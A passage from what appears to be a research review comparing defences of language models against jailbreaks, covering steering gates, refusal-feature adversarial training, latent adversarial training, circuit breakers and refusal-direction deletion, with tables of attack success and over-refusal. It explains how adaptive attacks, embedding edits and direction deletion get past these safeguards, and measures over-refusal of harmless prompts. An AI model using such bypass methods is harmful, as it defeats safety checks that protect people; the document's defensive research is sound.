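| AlphaSteer | 92.5% | 73.2% | 87.7% | 65.8% |

The models accepted these percentages of the harmless neighbours:

| Method | Qwen 2.5 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 98.6% | 99.2% | 97.1% | 98.8% |
| Always-on | 66.8% | 63.2% | 47.8% | 28.4% |
| CAST | 82.4% | 91.4% | 70.8% | 76.8% |
| AdaSteer | 84.4% | 96.0% | 65.3% | 86.7% |
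| AlphaSteer | 94.2% | 95.8% | 73.8% | 94.8% |

The next table gives the change in MMLU scores, in percentage points.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-on | −20.81 | −21.62 | −6.20 | −17.20 |
| CAST | −3.44 | −1.16 | −0.07 | −0.52 |
| AdaSteer | −2.50 | −11.85 | −5.81 | −4.00 |
| AlphaSteer | −4.88 | −10.29 | −2.50 | −10.20 |

Always-on steering lowered MMLU scores by 6 to 22 points and made Gemma refuse more than seven in ten harmless neighbours. With the selective methods, every model accepted more harmless neighbours, and MMLU scores nearly always fell less, so these methods spare harmless prompts to some extent.

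An intervention can leave general capability almost unchanged and still make a model refuse many more harmless prompts. On Llama, CAST raised refusal of harmful prompts from 31.2% to 81.5% and lowered MMLU by only 0.07 points, but acceptance of similar harmless prompts fell from 97.1% to 70.8%. With AlphaSteer on Qwen, acceptance fell less, from 98.6% without steering to 94.2%, but MMLU fell more, by 4.88 points.

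AlphaSteer's losses of about 10 points in Mistral and Gemma are surprising because its intervention is designed to vanish on harmless activations. The losses probably arise because its sample of harmless prompts came from two collections of instructions, whereas each MMLU prompt contains five worked examples followed by a multiple-choice question. Activations on MMLU prompts may well have components that the sample's activations lacked, like the third coordinate in the example above.

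The acceptance score counts only refusals, so it doesn't measure whether the accepted answers are good. With AdaSteer, Mistral accepted 96.0% of harmless neighbours, but its MMLU score fell by almost 12 points, and some of the accepted answers may have been worse too. PatchBench's other score would count harmless advice in reply to a harmful question as a failure. Models steered towards the assistant end of Lu and colleagues' axis often gave such advice instead of refusing.

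### How often the gate opened

CAST and always-on steering used the same refusal vector at the same strength in this test, so the difference between them comes from the gate. This allows a rough estimate of how often the gate opened:

share opened = (score without steering − score with CAST) ÷ (score without steering − score with always-on steering)

For harmless neighbours in Llama, this is (97.1 − 70.8) ÷ (97.1 − 47.8), or 53%. The estimate assumes that prompts that opened the gate respond to steering the same way as the others.

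| Prompts | Qwen 2.5 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful originals and variants | 76% | 61% | 88% | 58% |
| Harmless neighbours | 51% | 22% | 53% | 31% |
| MMLU questions | 17% | 5% | 1% | 3% |

In Llama, the gate seems to have opened on about 1% of MMLU questions but on half of the harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. It evidently responds to features that the harmful and harmless prompts share, such as topic or format, as well as to harm. Most everyday prompts are nothing like an attack, so the average user would notice little. The refusals would affect people whose work comes close to dangerous subjects, such as chemistry teachers and security engineers.

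The training data may explain part of this. Canesse and colleagues built the condition vector from 1,500 pairs of a harmful prompt and an ordinary instruction, and few of the ordinary instructions would mention weapons or hacking. A vector that represented only the topic would therefore separate the pairs almost as well as one that represented harm. Training the gate on harmless prompts about the same topics might make it more precise, but they used such prompts only to choose its settings.

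The causes of false refusals differ between models. With CAST, false refusals in Llama came more from prompts structured like an attack, while those in Gemma came more from prompts that used the same words as an attack. With AlphaSteer, Llama mostly answered harmless prompts containing alarming words but often refused harmless prompts structured like attacks. Many over-refusal tests use only prompts with alarming words, so they would have missed most of these AlphaSteer refusals.

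The main results hold up reasonably well to checks. When GPT-4o wrote the variations instead of Mistral Large, the average ranking of the methods stayed the same, although CAST's acceptance on Llama fell further, to 60.6%. WildGuard agreed with human judges on 92.6% of 202 responses. It missed more refusals than it wrongly flagged, so the true acceptance rates are probably slightly lower than those in the table. The methods also had an advantage because their settings were chosen on prompts of the same four kinds as the test prompts.

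### Attackers who know the defence

PatchBench takes its prompts from existing datasets, so nobody wrote them to get past these particular defences. Some aren't disguised, and both examples printed in the paper are plain questions. An attacker who knows how the gate works has to get a harmful answer while keeping the gate's reading below the threshold. Nobody has shown how hard this is for CAST, AdaSteer or AlphaSteer on the PatchBench failures.

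A condition vector is a kind of linear probe, and Kirch and colleagues found that probes trained on known jailbreaks often did worse than guessing on a new type. A gate could therefore miss a new attack, even one that wasn't designed to evade it. CAST's all-or-nothing switch can also obstruct gradient-based attacks, which would make the defence look stronger than it is, as happened with MeanSparse in image classifiers. Yin and colleagues did find that part of the harm signal survives existing jailbreaks, but those attacks weren't designed to suppress it.

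### Larger models

Canesse and colleagues also ran the four methods on Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters, though without MMLU.

| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbours accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 18.0% | 98.6% |
| Always-on | 62.5% | 94.5% |
| CAST | 44.6% | 94.6% |
| AdaSteer | 73.6% | 84.2% |
| AlphaSteer | 79.7% | 74.8% |

The same trade-off appears in this larger model, but the methods rank differently. Although always-on steering was the least selective method in all four smaller models, here it accepted almost as many harmless prompts as CAST and refused more harmful ones. AlphaSteer accepted the fewest harmless prompts. Results from small models are therefore a poor guide to which method a developer should use on a large one. None of these studies tested the strongest current models, which are larger still and mostly closed.

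### Long tasks

All the PatchBench prompts are single requests. In a long task, a model may read documents, use tools and write thousands of tokens, and the task can turn harmful well after the first prompt. According to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), the standard version of CAST checks its condition only while the model processes the prompt, so it would miss problems that arise later in the same answer. Capping acts at every token and is better suited to gradual drift, which Lu and colleagues observed in therapy-like and philosophical conversations of up to 15 turns. But they tested ability on short problems, so the effect of capping on long tasks is unknown.

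It seems possible to check during an answer whether the model will comply with a jailbreak prompt. Gautam and colleagues sampled 100 answers to one jailbreak prompt from each of three models. Activations from the first ten tokens of an answer predicted compliance well in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, but less well in Mistral 7B.

More checks also produce more false alarms. If each check has a 1% false alarm rate, roughly the estimate for Llama on MMLU, 100 independent checks would produce at least one false alarm in 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, of harmless tasks. The true figure would probably be lower, because checks within one task are not independent. But once CAST's gate opens, the steering stays on for the rest of the answer, so a single false alarm could spoil hours of harmless work.

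## Can training remove the weakness at a lower cost?

A developer can train a model to depend less on a fragile direction, as in the adversarial training of image classifiers, instead of steering or deleting the direction in a finished model. On small chat models, several training methods have cut jailbreak success sharply while lowering MMLU scores by less than 3 points, compared with 10 points for O'Brien and colleagues' milder clamp. Maths scores and willingness to answer harmless requests have sometimes fallen much further. It's also doubtful that training removes the weakness, because in some models it reappeared when researchers searched different layers or used a stronger attack.

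### Learning to refuse without the refusal direction

Many jailbreaks weaken the refusal direction, so a model that relies heavily on it answers harmful requests. Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) teaches the model to refuse even when that direction is missing. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) first measured how four kinds of attack shift activations in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. In all three models, the average shift pointed largely against the refusal direction. When the researchers reset the component along that direction to its usual value for harmful requests, most of the attacks stopped working.

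The training then repeats three steps:

1. Average the activations on 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests and take the difference at each layer. This is the current refusal feature. It changes as the model learns, so the procedure recomputes it every four training steps.
2. For a random share p of the harmful requests, remove the feature from the activations and train the model to refuse anyway.
3. Train on the other harmful requests with the feature in place, and on harmless requests with helpful answers.

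The loss is

loss = p·ℓ(refusal, feature removed) + (1 − p)·ℓ(refusal, feature present) + ℓ(helpful answer)

where ℓ is small when the model gives the desired reply a high probability. Once training ends, the model runs normally with its refusal feature in place.

As an invented example, suppose a model refuses a request when a₁ + 0.2a₂ is above 3, where a₁ is the refusal component and a₂ is some other cue, such as the mention of a weapon. A harmful request with a₁ = 4 and a₂ = 4 scores 4.8, but only 0.8 once an attack removes a₁. If training raises the weight on a₂ from 0.2 to 1, the request still scores 4 without a₁, and the model refuses. But a harmless question about a museum's swords, with a₁ = 0.5 and a₂ = 3, now scores 3.5 instead of 1.1, so the model refuses that too. How often ReFAT makes a model refuse harmless requests therefore depends on how well the substitute cues separate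 them from harmful ones.

Yu and colleagues trained on 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless conversations from the UltraChat dataset, and 150 XSTest prompts to discourage over-refusal. As a control, they ran ordinary refusal training on the same data without removing the feature. In the table, MT-Bench is another model's rating of reply quality, out of 10. The last three columns show how often an attack produced a harmful answer.

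| Model and training | MMLU | MT-Bench | XSTest prompts answered | Optimised suffix | PAIR | Refusal direction deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 65.9 | 7.24 | 97.2% | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% |
| Refusal training | 65.0 | 6.85 | 96.4% | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% |
| ReFAT | 65.2 | 6.98 | 97.6% | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B, original | 58.9 | 7.02 | 92.4% | 63.5% | 69.7% | 85.6% |
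| Refusal training | 58.2 | 6.70 | 88.4% | 57.5% | 43.4% | 70.0% |
| ReFAT | 58.2 | 6.94 | 88.4% | 16.6% | 21.8% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B, original | 52.0 | 6.60 | 89.2% | 61.4% | 38.4% | 92.8% |
| Refusal training | 52.4 | 6.46 | 88.4% | 54.7% | 29.5% | 44.2% |
| ReFAT | 52.4 | 6.53 | 88.7% | 11.6% | 8.8% | 18.8% |

ReFAT did at least as well as the control on every measure of usefulness, so the small losses came from fine-tuning on refusals in general, and removing the feature during training added no measurable loss. This is about the best result any method in this field has produced. However, the over-refusal test was biased in ReFAT's favour because the held-out prompts came from the same set as 150 of the training examples. The ability tests also left out GSM8K, where scores often fall even when MMLU scores don't.

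Some suffixes still worked after ReFAT. Several pushed the model into Italian or slangy English, unlike the plain English instructions used to compute the refusal feature. Yu and colleagues suggest computing it from more varied language.

They also argue that removing the refusal feature approximates the worst thing an attacker could do to the activations. They ranked shifts along refusal features against 99 random shifts of the same size, and shifts along the features from the last few layers did nearly the most damage. This is a weak test, because a random direction in thousands of dimensions hardly affects refusal.

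### Searching for the worst change inside the network

Latent adversarial training searches for the most damaging change instead of assuming that it lies along the refusal direction. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, added a change δ to the activations of the prompt's tokens at four layers. An inner attacker chooses δ, up to a maximum length, to minimise

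−log P(harmful answer) − log(1 − P(refusal))

The model's weights then change to minimise the reverse while δ is in place:

−log P(refusal) − log(1 − P(harmful answer))

A third term preserves the model's ability on UltraChat conversations that contain no attack. It either trains the model on UltraChat's answers or penalises any departure from the original model's predictions. Sheshadri and colleagues generally got better results from the penalty, probably because it doesn't make a good model imitate answers worse than its own.

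They combined the method with similar attacks on the embeddings, the vectors that represent input tokens. In Llama 3 8B, the success rate fell from 19.7% to 0.9% for optimised suffixes, and from 48.8% to 6.8% for attacks that write the opening of the model's reply. The model still answered 99.8% of a set of harmless requests. Its MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, while ordinary refusal training left it at 63.9%, so here the adversarial part of the training does seem responsible for the loss.

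Yu and colleagues later deleted the released model's refusal direction and found that it gave harmful answers 45.0% of the time, compared with 53.3% for the original Llama. The search for damaging changes had evidently left the model almost as dependent on that direction as before.

### Rerouting harmful states

Circuit breakers don't try to improve refusal. They change what happens inside the model once it starts producing harmful text, however the attacker got it there. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained the model on

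loss = c₁·max(0, cos(h′, h)) + c₂·|h′ − h|

where h is the original model's activation and h′ is the new one. The c₁ term applies to harmful text and falls to zero when h′ is at right angles to h. If h is (3, 4), for example, (4, −3) will do. Later layers that read harmful content along the old directions then find nothing there, and the output usually breaks down. The c₂ term applies to harmless text and keeps its activations where they were. Training begins with all the weight on rerouting and ends with the two terms weighted equally.

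The harmless text came from UltraChat and XSTest. For Llama 3, it also included some refusals to preserve the model's existing safeguard. Leaving out the refusals made the model somewhat more robust but less capable.

| | Mistral 7B before | Mistral 7B after | Llama 3 8B before | Llama 3 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 7.60 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| Average of six ability tests | 65.4 | 65.4 | 68.8 | 68.3 |
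| Ordinary user requests refused | 2.0% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 6.2% |
| Average attack success | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

The ability scores hardly moved, but Llama refused 31 of the 500 ordinary requests in the test, up from 11.

Zou and colleagues also left the model unchanged and trained a small classifier to stop any answer whose activations looked harmful. At about the same rate of false refusals, a smaller set of attacks on Llama succeeded 6.8% of the time on average with the classifier, compared with 3.1% with rerouting. The attackers didn't know about the classifier, so the comparison overstates how well it works. Still, detecting the harm signal in the activations gave much of the same protection as rerouting.

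Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, overcame this robustness with a few simple changes to an attack that edits the input embeddings directly. The modified attack succeeded every time, while Zou and colleagues had reported success rates of 15.7% and 9.6% for their version. Someone who can only type prompts can't edit embeddings, so the result is weak evidence of how often prompts would succeed. But it does show that the model could still produce harmful answers and that the rerouting could be bypassed. Defenses for image classifiers had also shown strong first results before better adaptive attacks defeated them.

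### Training on 66 statements about character

The methods above need thousands of harmful requests, and usually many harmless ones to repair the damage. *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) keeps the search for damaging activations but replaces the training data with 66 short statements from personality questionnaires, none of which mentions a harmful request. The model learns to agree with statements such as "I choose words with care" and to disagree with ones about malice or flattery, while the damaging activations push it towards the wrong reply.

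In Llama 3 8B, the success rate of optimised suffixes fell from 27% to 0% and that of PAIR from 25% to 3%. Llama 2 7B kept almost all its ability but gained little protection, with the suffix rate falling only from 40% to 34%. Le and colleagues also tried a setting tuned for safety. In Llama 3, it lowered harmful answers to plain requests from 5% to 1%, but GSM8K fell from 73.7% to 66.0% and MT-Bench from 7.34 to 4.67. The trade-off therefore remained, and the standard setting avoided these larger losses in capability only because it stopped earlier.

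In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) refined the method and trained only on undesirable statements, such as "I insult people", each paired with disagreement. They used no harmless data to preserve ability and stopped at step 30, just before scores began to fall. Attack success in Qwen3 8B dropped to nearly zero, while MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA scores stayed close to the original model's.

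However, over-refusal rose. On the hardest part of OR-Bench, the original Qwen model refused 53% of harmless prompts and the trained one refused 66%. If the trained model still refused everything the original did, it also refused more than a quarter of the prompts the original answered. A model with ordinary latent adversarial training refused 99%, and one with Le and colleagues' earlier version of personality training refused 97.3%.

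It isn't obvious why training a model to disagree with "I insult people" should stop a jailbreak. Merzouk and colleagues suspect that harm avoidance and these traits share directions inside the model. Models trained on shuffled or reversed answers could also eventually reach low attack success rates, but only by losing much of their ability, so some of their protection probably came from general damage. Two of the attacks adapted to the trained model, but none targeted the personality training itself.

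### Ability before and after on the same tests

Most of these studies used Llama 3 8B, so their results can be compared fairly directly. The table shows each team's measured changes from the original model, in percentage points except for MT-Bench.

| Training | Measured by | MMLU | GSM8K | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFAT | Yu and colleagues | −0.7 | not reported | −0.26 |
| Latent adversarial | Sheshadri and colleagues | −2.5 | not reported | −0.10 |
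| Latent adversarial | Yu and colleagues | −2.1 | not reported | −0.70 |
| Latent adversarial | Le and colleagues | −1.7 | −29.6 | −0.31 |
| Personality statements | Le and colleagues | −1.6 | −1.7 | −0.60 |

All three teams found that latent adversarial training lowers MMLU by about 2 points. Only Le and colleagues' GSM8K result, a fall from 75.4% to 45.8%, suggests serious damage. Some of that fall may come from a change in how the model writes its answers, which can cause errors in automatic marking, but a 30-point loss deserves more attention than it has had.

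Results for over-refusal conflict even more. Yu and colleagues found that the released version of Llama 3 with latent adversarial training answered 98.0% of XSTest prompts, slightly more than the original. Le and colleagues found that a model with latent adversarial training refused 99.6% of the hard OR-Bench prompts. Both results can be right, because the hard OR-Bench prompts look much more like attacks than the XSTest prompts do, but a developer who had run only XSTest would have missed the over-refusal.

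### The same behaviour with and without the wrapping

Consistency training starts from pairs of prompts, one clean and one with the same request inside a jailbreak or other misleading context. It trains the model to treat the wrapped prompt like the clean one. Gautam and colleagues compared four versions. One trains the model to give its own clean-prompt answer to the wrapped prompt. The others compare internal states on the tokens that the two prompts share, and minimise

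average over layers of d(state on clean prompt, state on wrapped prompt)

The state can be the residual stream, the activations inside each layer's neuron block, or the attention pattern. The distance d is the squared difference for the residual stream, one minus the cosine similarity for the neuron activations, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence for the attention pattern.

This comes closest to what a defender wants, because the model learns to ignore whatever the wrapping adds and nobody has to identify a direction. But wrapping often should matter. For example, a request for a story in a pirate's voice should produce different activations from a plain request. Training a model to match neuron activations stopped it from adopting harmful historical personas, but also made its answers under benign personas worse. Training it to match answers stopped the harmful personas without that side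 effect.

On jailbreaks, matching attention patterns gave the largest average improvement across five models, though the difference from residual-stream matching was within the margin of error. Matching answers stopped all the attacks that write the opening of the model's reply, while the internal versions gave no useful training signal for those attacks. All three internal versions also made one model behave worse after repeated rejection by a user. The main results measure only these vulnerabilities, so they can't be compared with the MMLU and GSM8K changes above.

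Training against one threat sometimes helped with another. Models trained to resist jailbreaks also became less sycophantic, which suggests that different kinds of wrapping exploit some of the same mechanisms. But consistency training depends on the model responding well to the unwrapped prompt. If the model answers a plain harmful request, the training will teach it to answer the wrapped version too.

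### Replacing a few directions instead of deleting them

He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, put latent adversarial training into a form close to the deletion described at the start of this report. They froze the model and trained only the edit

h′ = h − RᵀRh + Rᵀ(Wh + b)

where the rows of R are a small set of directions at right angles. The part RᵀRh is the activation's component along those directions, so the edit deletes it and writes in a learned replacement, Wh + b. With W and b at zero, this would be plain deletion.

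They tested it on text classifiers built from language models. The table gives results for classifying film reviews as positive or negative, under attacks that add an optimised suffix.

| Model | Clean accuracy: no defence | Full training | Low-rank | Attack success: no defence | Full training | Low-rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 95% | 98% | 97% | 2% | 15% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 100% | 95% | 98% | 99% | 10% | 26% |
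| Pythia 1.4B | 97% | 96% | 94% | 97% | 14% | 33% |

The low-rank edit had at most 0.02% as many parameters as the model, yet it stopped most of the attacks. In the two larger models, it also reduced clean accuracy less than full training did. So rewriting only a few directions may be enough to make a model much more robust, at least on an easy task with two classes. A chat model has to keep far more abilities, and He and colleagues leave open-ended text for future work. Random-suffix attacks on Qwen also succeeded more often after the edit (38%) than after full training (6%).

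### A controlled test of whether refusal gets harder to delete

If training spreads refusal over more directions, an attacker with access to the weights should have to delete more of them. *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?* (Merchan, Mody and Vogelstein, 2026) tested this with Llama 3.2 1B. Its main method, representation matching, penalises the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, the same difference that defines the refusal direction. A distillation term keeps the model's outputs close to those of the original model.

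They then deleted directions one after another and counted how many it took before they could be confident that the model refused fewer than 30% of harmful prompts. The refusal rates and ability scores below were measured before any deletion.

| Training | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | MMLU | GSM8K | Directions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.2% | 7.8% | 45.8% | 43.8% | 4 |
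| Ordinary fine-tuning | 98.6% | 6.2% | 45.5% | 39.8% | 5 |
| Distillation only | 97.8% | 3.6% | 45.8% | 42.5% | 5 |
| Matching and distillation | 95.2% | 3.6% | 45.7% | 43.9% | 11 |
| ReFAT, one pass through the data | 100% | 23.8% | 45.4% | 41.9% | 9 |
| ReFAT, three passes | 100% | 21.2% | 45.5% | 41.2% | 12 |

These figures show almost no drawback to matching with distillation, but they come from a search for directions that skipped the last fifth of the layers, following earlier practice. When Merchan and colleagues searched every layer, the matched model fell below the threshold after three deletions, while the untrained model didn't fall below it within 20. The training had apparently moved refusal into layers that the first search skipped. With an optimised choice of four directions, the matched model also refused fewer harmful prompts than the untrained one (22.2% against 31.2%).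 In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, one deletion was enough after matching, compared with two before it.

Surprisingly, a wider search does worse on the untrained model. The search picks one direction at a time, so an early choice can lead to a poor set. The count therefore depends on the search as well as the model, and a high count is weak evidence of safety.

ReFAT was more robust to the optimised deletions. After one pass of training, the model still refused 75.8% of harmful prompts with 16 directions deleted, compared with 26.8% for the untrained model. It also refused 26.4% of harmless prompts, but the 49-point gap between the two rates is still about twice the untrained model's 24-point gap.

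The over-refusal contradicts Yu and colleagues' results. Merchan and colleagues used a much smaller model, updated all its weights and didn't train on XSTest prompts, any of which might explain the difference. Adding distillation to ReFAT in a separate, shorter run cut refusals of harmless prompts from 27.2% to 1.6%, but the resulting model scored 3.7 points lower on MMLU than the original. Merchan and colleagues did only one training run per method, so small differences may be due to chance.

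### Removed, spread out or moved?

After every kind of training that Merchan and colleagues tried, a classifier using the model's activations could still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones about 99% of the time. This is expected, because a model must represent harm somewhere to refuse selectively. We therefore can't use such classifiers to measure how training affected the weakness. Deleting directions from the trained model is more informative.

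| What training did | Old refusal direction deleted | A few directions deleted after a new search |
|---|---|---|
| Left the dependence in place | Refusal fails | Refusal fails |
| Moved it elsewhere | Refusal holds | Refusal fails |
| Spread the safeguard out | Refusal holds | Refusal weakens gradually |
| Removed the weakness | Refusal holds | Refusal holds |

By this test, latent adversarial training left most of the dependence in place in Llama 3, and representation matching mostly moved it. ReFAT is the most likely to have spread the dependence out, though some of its apparent strength comes from refusing more requests of all kinds. None of the methods has been shown to reach the last row. Circuit breakers target harmful content instead of refusal, and the embedding attack suggests that they left another way to elicit that content.

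Personality training still needs this test, and Merzouk and colleagues call a comparison with the refusal direction the natural next step. Gautam and colleagues found that the three internal versions of consistency training act through a single linear pathway in the residual stream, so their protection may be as easy to delete as the original refusal direction.

The new search has to cover every layer and optimise its choice of directions, or a weakness that has only moved will look like one that has spread out. Researchers should also test new jailbreaks, designed against the trained model and written in several languages. They should compare models that refuse harmless requests at the same rate, and include a control model given ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. In Merchan and colleagues' study, that control lost 4 points on GSM8K without any adversarial training, more than either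 version of ReFAT lost.
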